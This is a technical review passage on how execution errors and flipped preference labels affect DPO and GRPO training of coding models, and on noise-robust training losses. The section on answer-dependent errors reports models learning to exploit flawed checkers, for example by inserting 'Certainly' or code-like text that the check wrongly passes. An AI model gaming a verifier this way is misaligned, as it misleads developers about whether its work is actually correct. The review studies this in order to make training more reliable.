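Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training to judge how sensitive a model will be to wrong labels. This could be a useful warning for pairs of programs. If the model represents a reliable fix and an unreliable one in nearly the same way, the theory suggests it needs many more pairs to learn the difference from noisy labels. The tests with statements don't show how large the distance would have to be for code.

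### Why finite data and long training make flips worse

Im and Li find that, when the groups are hard to separate, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the earlier rough measure of the value of $N$ labels, $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels would take about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

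Such a loss matters less for a dataset of 170,000 conversations than for a small set of agent runs. At a flip rate of 20%, the large dataset's labels would be as useful as about 61,000 clean ones, while the 1,150 pairs that Yuan and colleagues collected from their tool-using agent would be as useful as only about 410. The mild effects in the DPO experiments may therefore understate the harm flipped labels do when the dataset is small.

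Overfitting causes further damage. The shrinkage formula assumes that the model sees enough labels for each comparison to estimate how often each response wins. With 20% flips and a response that is always better, the correct and flipped labels would balance at an implicit margin $m$ for which

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 1.39$$

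In a real dataset, each pair usually appears with only one label, so a wrong label isn't offset by a correct one for the same pair. The DPO loss for that pair, $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, approaches zero only as the margin $m_\theta$ goes to infinity. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* identifies this unlimited incentive to increase the margin as a cause of over-optimization in DPO. If the model can recognise an individual reversed pair, it can keep lowering the probability of the better response relative to the worse one for as long as training continues.

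Flipped pairs also gain influence during training, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. With 20% flips, their share of the total gradient weight is 20% at the start and 40% once the model favours the better responses by a margin of 1. At a margin of 1.39, their share reaches half. The correct and flipped pairs then cancel out on the pattern they share, and the model can reduce its loss further mainly by memorising individual pairs.

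Liang and colleagues observed a decline that fits this explanation. When they trained Mistral-7B on summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With the original labels, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs. A second or third epoch can therefore make a moderate amount of label noise more harmful, at least for these summaries.

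DPO loss wasn't a reliable way to identify the flipped pairs, either. Only about 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth of the training data were flipped, so deleting that fifth would have mostly removed pairs whose labels the researchers hadn't flipped. The gap in loss between flipped and unflipped pairs also narrowed as training continued.

Early in training, flips mainly slow learning, because correct and wrong labels partly cancel out. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the average push towards the better responses at the first step is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which leaves 80% of it at 10% flips and 40% at 30%. In an experiment with film reviews, Wu and colleagues found that flipping 10% or 30% of the labels made the model move away from its reference more slowly over one epoch and slowed the rise in its reward.

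Wu and colleagues tried lowering $\beta$ to make up for 40% flips, but no value they tested matched the results with unflipped labels. A lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference, can offset smaller reward differences, but it can't restore the information that the flips removed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The same amount of noise can look harmless or serious depending on the measure. Preference accuracy measures how well a model ranks two existing responses, while win rate measures how often the model's own responses win comparisons. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shows that the two can diverge even without added flips. Conservative DPO, a DPO variant, was the best at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, but its own plans won only 75.96% of comparisons, against 83.16% for standard DPO.

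Accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. In the same study, standard DPO correctly ranked 94.0% of test pairs from the same sources as the training pairs, but between 61% and 67% of pairs with plans written by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. A model that seems to tolerate flipped labels when tested on familiar pairs might therefore do worse on new kinds of responses.

Win rates depend on the opponent. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, Mistral-7B's odds of winning fell by about a quarter on both UltraFeedback and TL;DR, although its win rate fell 3.5 points on UltraFeedback and 7.2 points on TL;DR. The larger drop in points doesn't show that the summaries are more sensitive to flips, because the same change in odds moves the win rate less for a model that beats a weak opponent 86% of the time than for one that wins about half of its comparisons.

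Another reason for the disagreement is that a label of "0% flips" only means that the researchers added none. Im and Li cite earlier work that puts the noise in Anthropic HH at roughly 25% to 30%. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is already wrong and researchers flip a random share $e$, the total flip rate follows from

$$1-2\varepsilon = (1-2\eta)(1-2e)$$

If $\eta$ = 25%, flipping 40% of the labels raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 45%, because some of the flips correct wrong labels. The experiment by Wu and colleagues would then compare two noisy datasets. They suspect that the original labels contain errors, because their noise-tolerant version of DPO did better than standard DPO even without added flips.

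Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of $0.25 + 0.5a$. The measured drop from 63.63% to 55.23% would then correspond to a real drop from about 77% to 60%, twice as large. This correction is rough because many of the supposed errors may be disagreements between people about which answer is better.

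In the experiment with everyday plans, the same model labelled the training data and judged the results, so its original labels probably matched the final test much more closely. This may be one reason DPO tolerated the flipped labels so well there. An agent pipeline would be comparable if it used the same test suite for training and evaluation. The trained agent could then score well despite many random flips, but any bias in the test suite would affect both the labels and the scores.

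The measured harm from flipped labels also depends on when training stops. The planning study compared the last four versions of each model saved before its answers became too long, and reported the best one. This can hide the harm that flips do late in training. Liang and colleagues report a main win rate of 49.6% for Mistral-7B on summaries with 40% flips, but the win rate was only 44.4% after the second epoch and 44.6% after the third. A developer who always trains for three epochs should therefore expect a larger drop in win rate than the main figure suggests. Choosing a better stopping point requires test results that are more reliable than the training labels.

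## How real execution errors differ from random flips

The flip experiments gave every pair the same chance of a wrong label. Real execution errors are less evenly spread. A broken test affects every attempt at its task, a stalled machine fails correct programs but rarely passes incorrect ones, and small variations decide close comparisons more often than clear ones. Execution errors also tend to create spurious pairs, whereas the flip experiments reversed real ones.

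The most relevant experiments on these patterns come from reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own attempts instead of on preference pairs. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, and Rad and colleagues both mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the software calculates an advantage for each attempt:

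$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As with preference pairs, only differences between attempts at the same task matter, so the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal.

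### Four ways to corrupt test results

Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each model made 16 attempts per problem, and each attempt's score was the share of tests it passed. The researchers corrupted these results during training, then evaluated the models with the correct tests on 90 other problems.

The results for one problem form a grid, with a row for each attempt and a column for each test. The researchers flipped single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid, each with a probability of 10%. The table shows the best average share of tests passed, in percent:

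| What flips together | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| The entire grid | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| One test, for all attempts | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| All tests of one attempt | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Single results | 87.5 | 85.4 |

Before training, the two models scored 60.9% and 48.7%, so most of the improvement remained under every kind of noise. Errors shared by all attempts lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, while errors that affected attempts separately lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Each figure comes from only one to three runs, and Plesner and colleagues don't consider the differences substantial. Still, the pattern is the same for both models, and it matters for preference pairs.

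A likely reason is that separate errors create differences between equally good attempts. If all 16 attempts are correct, flipping each row with 10% probability gives them unequal scores 81% of the time, and flipping single cells does so 99% of the time. Flipping a column or the entire grid changes all 16 scores by the same amount, so the group still has no effect on training.

The researchers then varied how often the entire grid flipped for Qwen3 8B, using three to six runs per noise rate. The last column averages two evaluations near the end of training:

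| Grids flipped | Best score | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| 5% | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| 10% | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| 25% | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| 30% | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 40% | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| 50% | 59.9 | 35.5 |

With up to 20% of results flipped, the score late in training stayed within a point of the score without noise, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score dropped sharply between 30% and 40%. At 50%, the flipped and unflipped results should cancel out, yet the best score was above the untrained model's. The researchers left intact the software's penalty for answers that contained no code, so the model could still learn to produce an answer in the right format.

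In a smaller test with multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 60.0% without noise, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. Each result comes from a single run.

Flipping the entire grid reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, apart from the effect of the format penalty. If flips occur at rate $p$, the average advantage is therefore $(1-2p)A_i$. This is the same shrinkage that random flips cause in preference labels.

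### The same error rate produces different pairs

A flip experiment on finished pairs is the counterpart of flipping the entire grid, because it reverses comparisons without creating new ones. Real failures usually strike in other ways. Take the earlier example of 1,000 candidate pairs, 800 with two correct results and 200 with one correct and one incorrect, and suppose that errors occur at a rate of 10%:

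| How errors strike | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Spurious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished labels flip at random | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Both results of a comparison flip together | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Each result flips independently | 162 | 2 | 144 |
| Each correct result may fail independently | 180 | 0 | 144 |
| Both results fail together | 180 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, which resembles a flaky test, 44% of the dataset is spurious. The last row resembles an outage that affects both branches, which only removes pairs. Neither row has the 20 reversed pairs that a flip experiment produces.

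Spurious pairs don't directly contradict the real ones. If chance decides which of two equally good programs fails, the resulting preferences should roughly cancel out over many pairs, but they can still add noise to a small dataset. Training on these pairs also lowers the probability of correct programs.

In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, separate errors did more harm than shared ones, which suggests that results from flipped labels could understate the damage from flaky tests at the same error rate per run. But those experiments used GRPO, and none of these studies puts realistic test failures into DPO pairs. A direct test could build the five datasets in the table from one pool of reliably scored runs and train the same model on each. It would also need versions with equal numbers of pairs to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of dataset size.

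### False passes and false failures

Execution errors are often one-sided. Rad and colleagues studied what this does to training, using the index $J = 1 - f - g$, where $f$ is the false-failure rate and $g$ the false-pass rate. A correct attempt has an average score of $1-f$ and an incorrect one an average of $g$, so the gap between them is $J$. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the scores, $s$. In the simplest version of their theory, with one correct and one incorrect type of answer, the probability $w$ of an incorrect answer changes during training as

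$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, incorrect answers become rarer, and if it is below zero, they take over. According to the theory, noise that leaves $J$ positive slows training without changing where it ends up.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for two epochs, with eight attempts per problem and independent errors in each attempt's score. They ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt:

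| $J$ | False passes | False failures | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. Two epochs are too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. At $J$ = 0.7 the model lost about a quarter of its improvement. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, flipping 15% of entire grids also gave $J$ = 0.7 but lowered performance by less than a point. Their model trained on each problem many more times, and their errors were shared within the group, so either difference could explain the smaller loss.

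The rule about the sign carries over to preference pairs. For one correct and one incorrect result, the chance of a correct label minus the chance of a reversed one is

$$(1-f)(1-g) - fg = 1 - f - g = J$$

With the error rates in the last row of the table, 20% of such comparisons would produce a correct label and 30% a reversed one.

But $J$ says nothing about spurious pairs, which also depend on how often the model is right. Suppose that a pipeline compares two independent attempts at each problem, and that all problems are equally difficult:

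| Share of attempts that are correct | Spurious pairs with 70% false failures | Spurious pairs with 70% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 9% | 83% |
| 87.2% | 83% | 9% |

False passes and false failures both give $J$ = 0.3, and neither produces a reversed pair. With a weak model, false passes damage the dataset far more than false failures do, because most comparisons are between two incorrect answers; the reverse is true with a strong model.

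The equation for GRPO has a similar asymmetry. At a success rate of 12.8%, it predicts that training starts about 2.3 times as fast with the false failures as with the false passes, because the false failures give the scores a smaller standard deviation. This agrees with the experiment, where false failures gave the better result. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are especially dangerous, but under their equation false failures become the worse error once most answers are correct. A capable agent gets most answers correct, so if its tests are flaky, its developers can't assume that false failures are the milder problem.

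### Errors that depend on the answer

Random errors affect correct answers regardless of how the model wrote them. When a time limit fails slow but correct programs, however, the model can learn to avoid the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A check that failed correct answers written in a particular format had the same effect, since the models learned to avoid the format.

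Systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the check passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving before they reached the normal level. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like answers with arbitrary numbers, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct number, either slightly above or slightly below it, did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it initially let fewer wrong answers through.

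Egashira and colleagues argue that $J$ can't predict such outcomes either, because the error rates change as the model changes what it writes. This feedback is weaker in DPO on a fixed dataset. The model can't collect new rewards for a loophole it discovers during training, nor can it recover from false failures as the models in reinforcement learning did, by trying a new format that the check accepts. It can still learn a loophole that already separates chosen from rejected responses in the data.

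### One fault, many pairs

A wrong label in a fixed DPO dataset also stays wrong every time the model sees it, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. With 48 problems per step, it returned to each of the 374 problems about 33 times in 260 steps. If 30% of the grids flip, fewer than 1% of problems would be wrong in most of those visits; at 40%, about 12% would be. The researchers leave persistent errors to future work, so the 20% or 30% noise that their training tolerated isn't a safe limit for preference pairs.

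Errors in a dataset can also cluster. Take 100 tasks with ten pairs each and a flip rate of 10%:

| | Each pair flips independently | All pairs of a task flip together |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, with standard deviation | 100 ± 9 | 100 ± 30 |
| Chance that most of a task's labels are wrong | about 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 10 |

When labels flip independently, the nine or so correct pairs from a task outweigh the wrong one. If all of a task's labels flip together, no pair from that task contradicts the error. Pairs from other tasks can correct it if they involve the same behavior, such as waiting for a download to finish, but not if the error concerns a library that appears only in that task.

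Errors cluster easily when a pipeline reuses a score, as *Davinci-Tool* does with its trunk. If the trunk were wrongly marked as a failure, the resulting spurious pairs would all train the model against the decisions in that run, so they wouldn't cancel out as independent spurious pairs tend to. A developer estimating noise from a sample of pairs should therefore sample whole tasks, because ten pairs that share a score give little more information about the error rate than one.

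### Errors at near-ties

Labels are least reliable for near-ties, but each wrong label there should also do less harm. If accurate labels favour the better response 99% of the time, flipping them reduces that to 1%, a change of 98 percentage points. For a near-tie where the better response wins 60% of the time, flipping the labels reduces that to 40%, a change of 20 points, or about a fifth as much.

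Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, compared errors at near-ties with more serious ones. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, and corrupted the rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, while top-rank corruption moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well models trained with DPO ranked responses to new prompts, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking 1:

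| Training rankings corrupted | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| 40%, near-tie | 0.266 | 0.291 |
| 40%, top-rank | 0.244 | 0.302 |
| 100%, near-tie | 0.261 | 0.281 |
| 100%, top-rank | 0.036 | 0.039 |

Both models kept almost 90% of their score even when every ranking had its closest neighbours swapped, but they did little better than guessing when every ranking had the wrong response at the top. The results are less clear when 40% of rankings had errors, because top-rank errors were worse than neighbour swaps for the smaller model but slightly better for the larger one, and the figures have no error bars.

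The comparison corrupts equal shares of rankings, but the proportion of flipped pairs can differ. A near-tie swap reverses one of the six pairs in a ranking, while top-rank corruption, which moves the second, third or fourth response to the top, reverses one, two or three pairs respectively. Top-rank corruption also always puts the wrong response first, which is especially harmful if DPO uses the top response as the chosen one. The experiment supports the expectation that near-tie errors are milder, but part of the gap comes from how many pairs are wrong and where they fall in the ranking.

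Errors at near-ties may be harder to remove, because a wrong label on a close comparison looks plausible. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform flips with several kinds of uneven noise in simulated robots, at rates from 10% to 40%. One kind flips the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, and others depend on how similar two movements are or how much force the joints use. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, did much worse under some kinds of uneven noise, and methods without any filter outperformed it in most settings. For a walking robot, however, RIME did better with errors that depended on joint force than with uniform flips. A filter that works well on random flips therefore needs a separate test on the errors a pipeline actually makes.

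## Training losses that allow for noise and ties

Changing the training loss can limit the harm from wrong labels that a developer can't find. The simplest changes use one flip rate (the probability that a label is reversed) for the whole dataset. Others estimate a flip rate for each pair, or accept a tie as a third kind of label.

### Label smoothing and the debiased loss

Let $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ be the plain DPO loss for a pair with implicit margin $m$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With the labels swapped, the same pair would have the loss $\ell(-m)$. The smoothed loss, known as conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the two according to the flip rate:

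$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to a 2023 note by Mitchell. They propose a debiased loss, robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Take a flip rate of 0.2 and a pair with an implicit margin of 2. The plain loss is $\ell(2) = 0.127$, and the loss with swapped labels is $\ell(-2) = 2.127$. The smoothed loss is then 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527, and the debiased loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540. In the table, the weight is the factor that sets how hard a training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down:

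| Loss | Value at margin 2 | Margin with the lowest loss | Weight at margin 2 | Weight at margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.127 | infinite | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.527 | 1.39 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | −0.540 | infinite | 0.45 | 1.21 |

The differences are easier to see after a small rearrangement. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the two losses equal

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

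The plain loss approaches zero as the margin grows. cDPO adds a penalty that grows with the margin, so its loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 1.39$, where the model gives the chosen response an 80% chance of being the better one. At a margin of 2, which is past this minimum, the weight is negative and training reduces the margin. rDPO instead subtracts a term that grows with the margin. Once $\ell(m)$ is close to zero, each additional unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.33, so the loss on a single pair has no lower bound. It is −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100.

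A negative loss makes sense as part of an average. If the same comparison appears five times, four times with the correct label and once reversed, the correct copies each have a loss of −0.540 and the reversed one has a loss of 2.794. Their average is 0.127, which equals the plain loss for a correct label. Over many pairs that share a pattern, rDPO therefore behaves on average like plain DPO on clean data. But a real dataset usually contains each pair only once, and a model that memorises pairs can keep lowering the rDPO loss indefinitely, including on the reversed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the model's scores are bounded. A developer has to keep training short or limit the margin in some other way.

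cDPO has a different weakness. It stops a single reversed label from pushing the margin further than 1.39 in the wrong direction, but it doesn't correct the average. If 20% of the labels for a shared pattern are reversed, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.39, whereas cDPO settles at 0.75 because smoothing shrinks the preference a second time.

### Results with one flip rate for all pairs

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews, and these were the average scores:

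| Loss | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same corrections apply to a reward model, with the difference between its two scores in place of the implicit margin. When the researchers trained reward models on the flipped labels and used those models for reinforcement learning, the average score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing.

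These conditions suit rDPO well. The flips were random, every pair concerned the same simple trait, and the researchers had removed pairs with similar sentiment scores. Training lasted a thousand steps of 16 pairs, or only 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time to memorise. On conversations, where the researchers assumed a flip rate of 10%, the differences between the losses were smaller. Plain DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%.

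Debiasing can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. According to its developers' analysis, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs at flip rate $\varepsilon$ as plain DPO needs with clean labels.

Scoring some results twice gives an estimate of an execution pipeline's error rate, but a single rate may describe the errors poorly. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate pairs, the dataset had 194 correct pairs and 47 spurious ones. The flip rate is zero for the correct pairs and undefined for the spurious pairs, because they have no correct label to flip.

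### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The bracket is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether correct or flipped. If $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.2, the loss can't exceed $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$, however negative the margin. Such a pair has a weight of 0.23 at a margin of −2 and only 0.02 at −5, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 under plain DPO. A pair with $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses direction.

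Chowdhury and colleagues object that a loss of this form is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the clean loss. Xu and colleagues prove that it still has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss if the flip probabilities are right. Both claims are true, but the location of the minimum is what matters for training.

The flip probabilities come from a logistic regression on features of the pair, such as the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. For their main test, the researchers made the flips depend on such features too. They trained Pythia-1B on the UltraFeedback answers and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly:

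| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was no less accurate with 40% of preferences flipped than with 20%, presumably because it had largely learned the rule used to flip them. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic model like the one in their method, although they gave the method only the length features. With 40% flipped, rDPO, which assumes that flips are random, did worse than guessing.

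FA-DPO's advantage in answer quality was less consistent. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 69.8% and plain DPO's was 64.4%. But plain DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.4%, when only 20% were flipped, so factors other than the amount of label noise also affect these win rates. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, the win rates were 68.5% for FA-DPO and 56.1% for plain DPO.

A stalled test machine doesn't change a program's length or wording, so text features may miss many execution errors. The regression could instead use the repository, the machine, the running time and the number of network requests. Xu and colleagues didn't test such features, but using them would not require changing the loss.

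### Correcting labels and capping losses

Winsorized DPO (*wDPO*; Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit margins in each training batch to change the loss in two stages, and needs no separate model of the flips. Winsorizing is a statistical method that pulls extreme values towards the rest.

Label correction begins after 30% of training. The method selects the few pairs in a batch for which the model most strongly favours the rejected response, and partly swaps their labels. It uses the cDPO formula but replaces $\varepsilon$ with a separate correction weight $w_i$ for each pair. At a margin of −3, a correction weight of 0.5 lowers the pair's influence from 0.95 to 0.45. The average correction weight in a batch can't exceed 0.3.

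The method then caps the largest losses, many of which come from near-ties. If $\tau$ is the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch, a loss $\tilde\ell_i$ above it becomes

$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\tilde\ell_i + \lambda_i\,\tau$$

where $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more extreme losses. Each stage helped by itself, and the cap helped more than the label correction.

Liu and colleagues flipped random labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, and trained Pythia-2.8B on it. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates:

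| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | wDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 55.1% |

wDPO is far ahead in every row, but it is already 15.7 points ahead of plain DPO without added flips. Between 0% and 30% flips it lost 4.8 points, twice as many as plain DPO, so the win rates don't show that it tolerates flips better. Errors in the original labels could explain part of its lead. The safety results are more favourable. The share of successful attacks rose by 9 points with wDPO and 12 with plain DPO according to one automatic judge, and by 1 and 6 points according to another.

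In all these experiments, the researchers compared their own method with others, mostly on noise they created themselves. It is therefore useful to check how a loss performs as a baseline in other researchers' experiments. rDPO beat plain DPO by one to two points in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, rDPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate, although it tolerated flips better on their other dataset. cDPO ended below plain DPO on film reviews and did about equally well in the flip test on PKU-SafeRLHF. It had higher win rates than plain DPO in the Pythia-1B tests with added flips, but a slightly lower one with Mistral-7B at 40% flips. None of these experiments used labels with real execution errors.

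### When the model disagrees with a correct label

Both FA-DPO and wDPO can give a label less weight because the model strongly prefers the other response. But the model may have that preference because it hasn't yet learned from pairs like this one. Suppose its training data contained many programs with fixed pauses, so it strongly prefers fix B, the half-second pause, to fix A, which waits for the download. A correct label in favour of fix A can then look like an error, and weakening or reversing it would preserve the preference that the developer wants to change.

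How often this happens depends on how clean the dataset is. Assume that the model strongly contradicts 60% of the wrong labels and 4% of the correct ones (both figures are invented):

| Flip rate | Pairs that the model strongly contradicts | Share of these with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 79% |
| 5% | 7% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 13% |

Swapping the contradicted labels would help at a flip rate of 20%, but at 5% or less it would introduce more errors than it fixed. A developer who has already removed most errors with reruns and fresh sandboxes therefore has the least to gain from this correction.

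Experiments support the objection. In the flip experiments by Liang and colleagues, only about a third of the pairs with the highest losses had flipped labels, so swapping them all would have spoiled about two correct labels for each one it fixed. Liu and colleagues found that wDPO worked about equally well with correction limits between 0.05 and 0.4 but got worse when the limit was too high, which they attribute to correcting pairs that were merely hard or nearly tied. Capping the losses too strongly also hurt performance, because it suppressed informative hard pairs.

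With execution data, the pipeline can use the model's disagreement with the labels to choose which pairs to rerun. At a flip rate of 5%, it would rerun both candidates in 7% of pairs. If fix A keeps passing and fix B sometimes fails, the pair stays in the dataset at full weight.

### Losses that keep ties

Plain DPO has no label for "equally good", so developers usually drop such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with either of two older models that give ties their own probability.

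Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' probabilities of winning:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

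The loss is $-\log P(\text{win})$ for a pair with a clear winner and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tied pair. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ in the Rao-Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's, so in both models two responses with a margin of zero tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives a 71% chance of a win, 25% of a tie and 4% of a loss, while Davidson's gives 53%, 39% and 7%. Training on a tied pair moves the margin towards zero, and at a margin of 2 the gradient of the Rao-Kupper loss is about three times as large as that of Davidson's.

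To test these losses, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used the margins of an earlier DPO model to identify ties. One plain DPO run reached a BLEURT score of 67.7 by writing long, repetitive translations, which BLEURT fails to penalise. Leaving that run out, the table shows each method's best translation score and its win rate on summaries at $\beta$ = 0.3. KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from its reference:

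| Training | Best BLEURT score | Lowest KL divergence at that score | Win rate on summaries | KL divergence on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, ties dropped | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| Plain DPO, ties labelled as wins | 66.6 | 18.2 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties labelled as ties | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties labelled as ties | 67.1 | 13.3 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

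Labelling ties as wins gave the worst results on both tasks. Reversing all the labels on the tied summaries changed the win rate from 58.6% to 60.9%. The test used only 256 summaries, so this difference is within the sampling error of about 3 points. The labels on the near-ties therefore carried little useful information, as expected of spurious pairs.

Tie-aware training matched plain DPO's translation score in the table while staying closer to the reference model. On summaries, plain DPO without ties and the Davidson version both reached a 71.5% win rate at their best values of $\beta$, so dropping ties did not lower the highest win rate.

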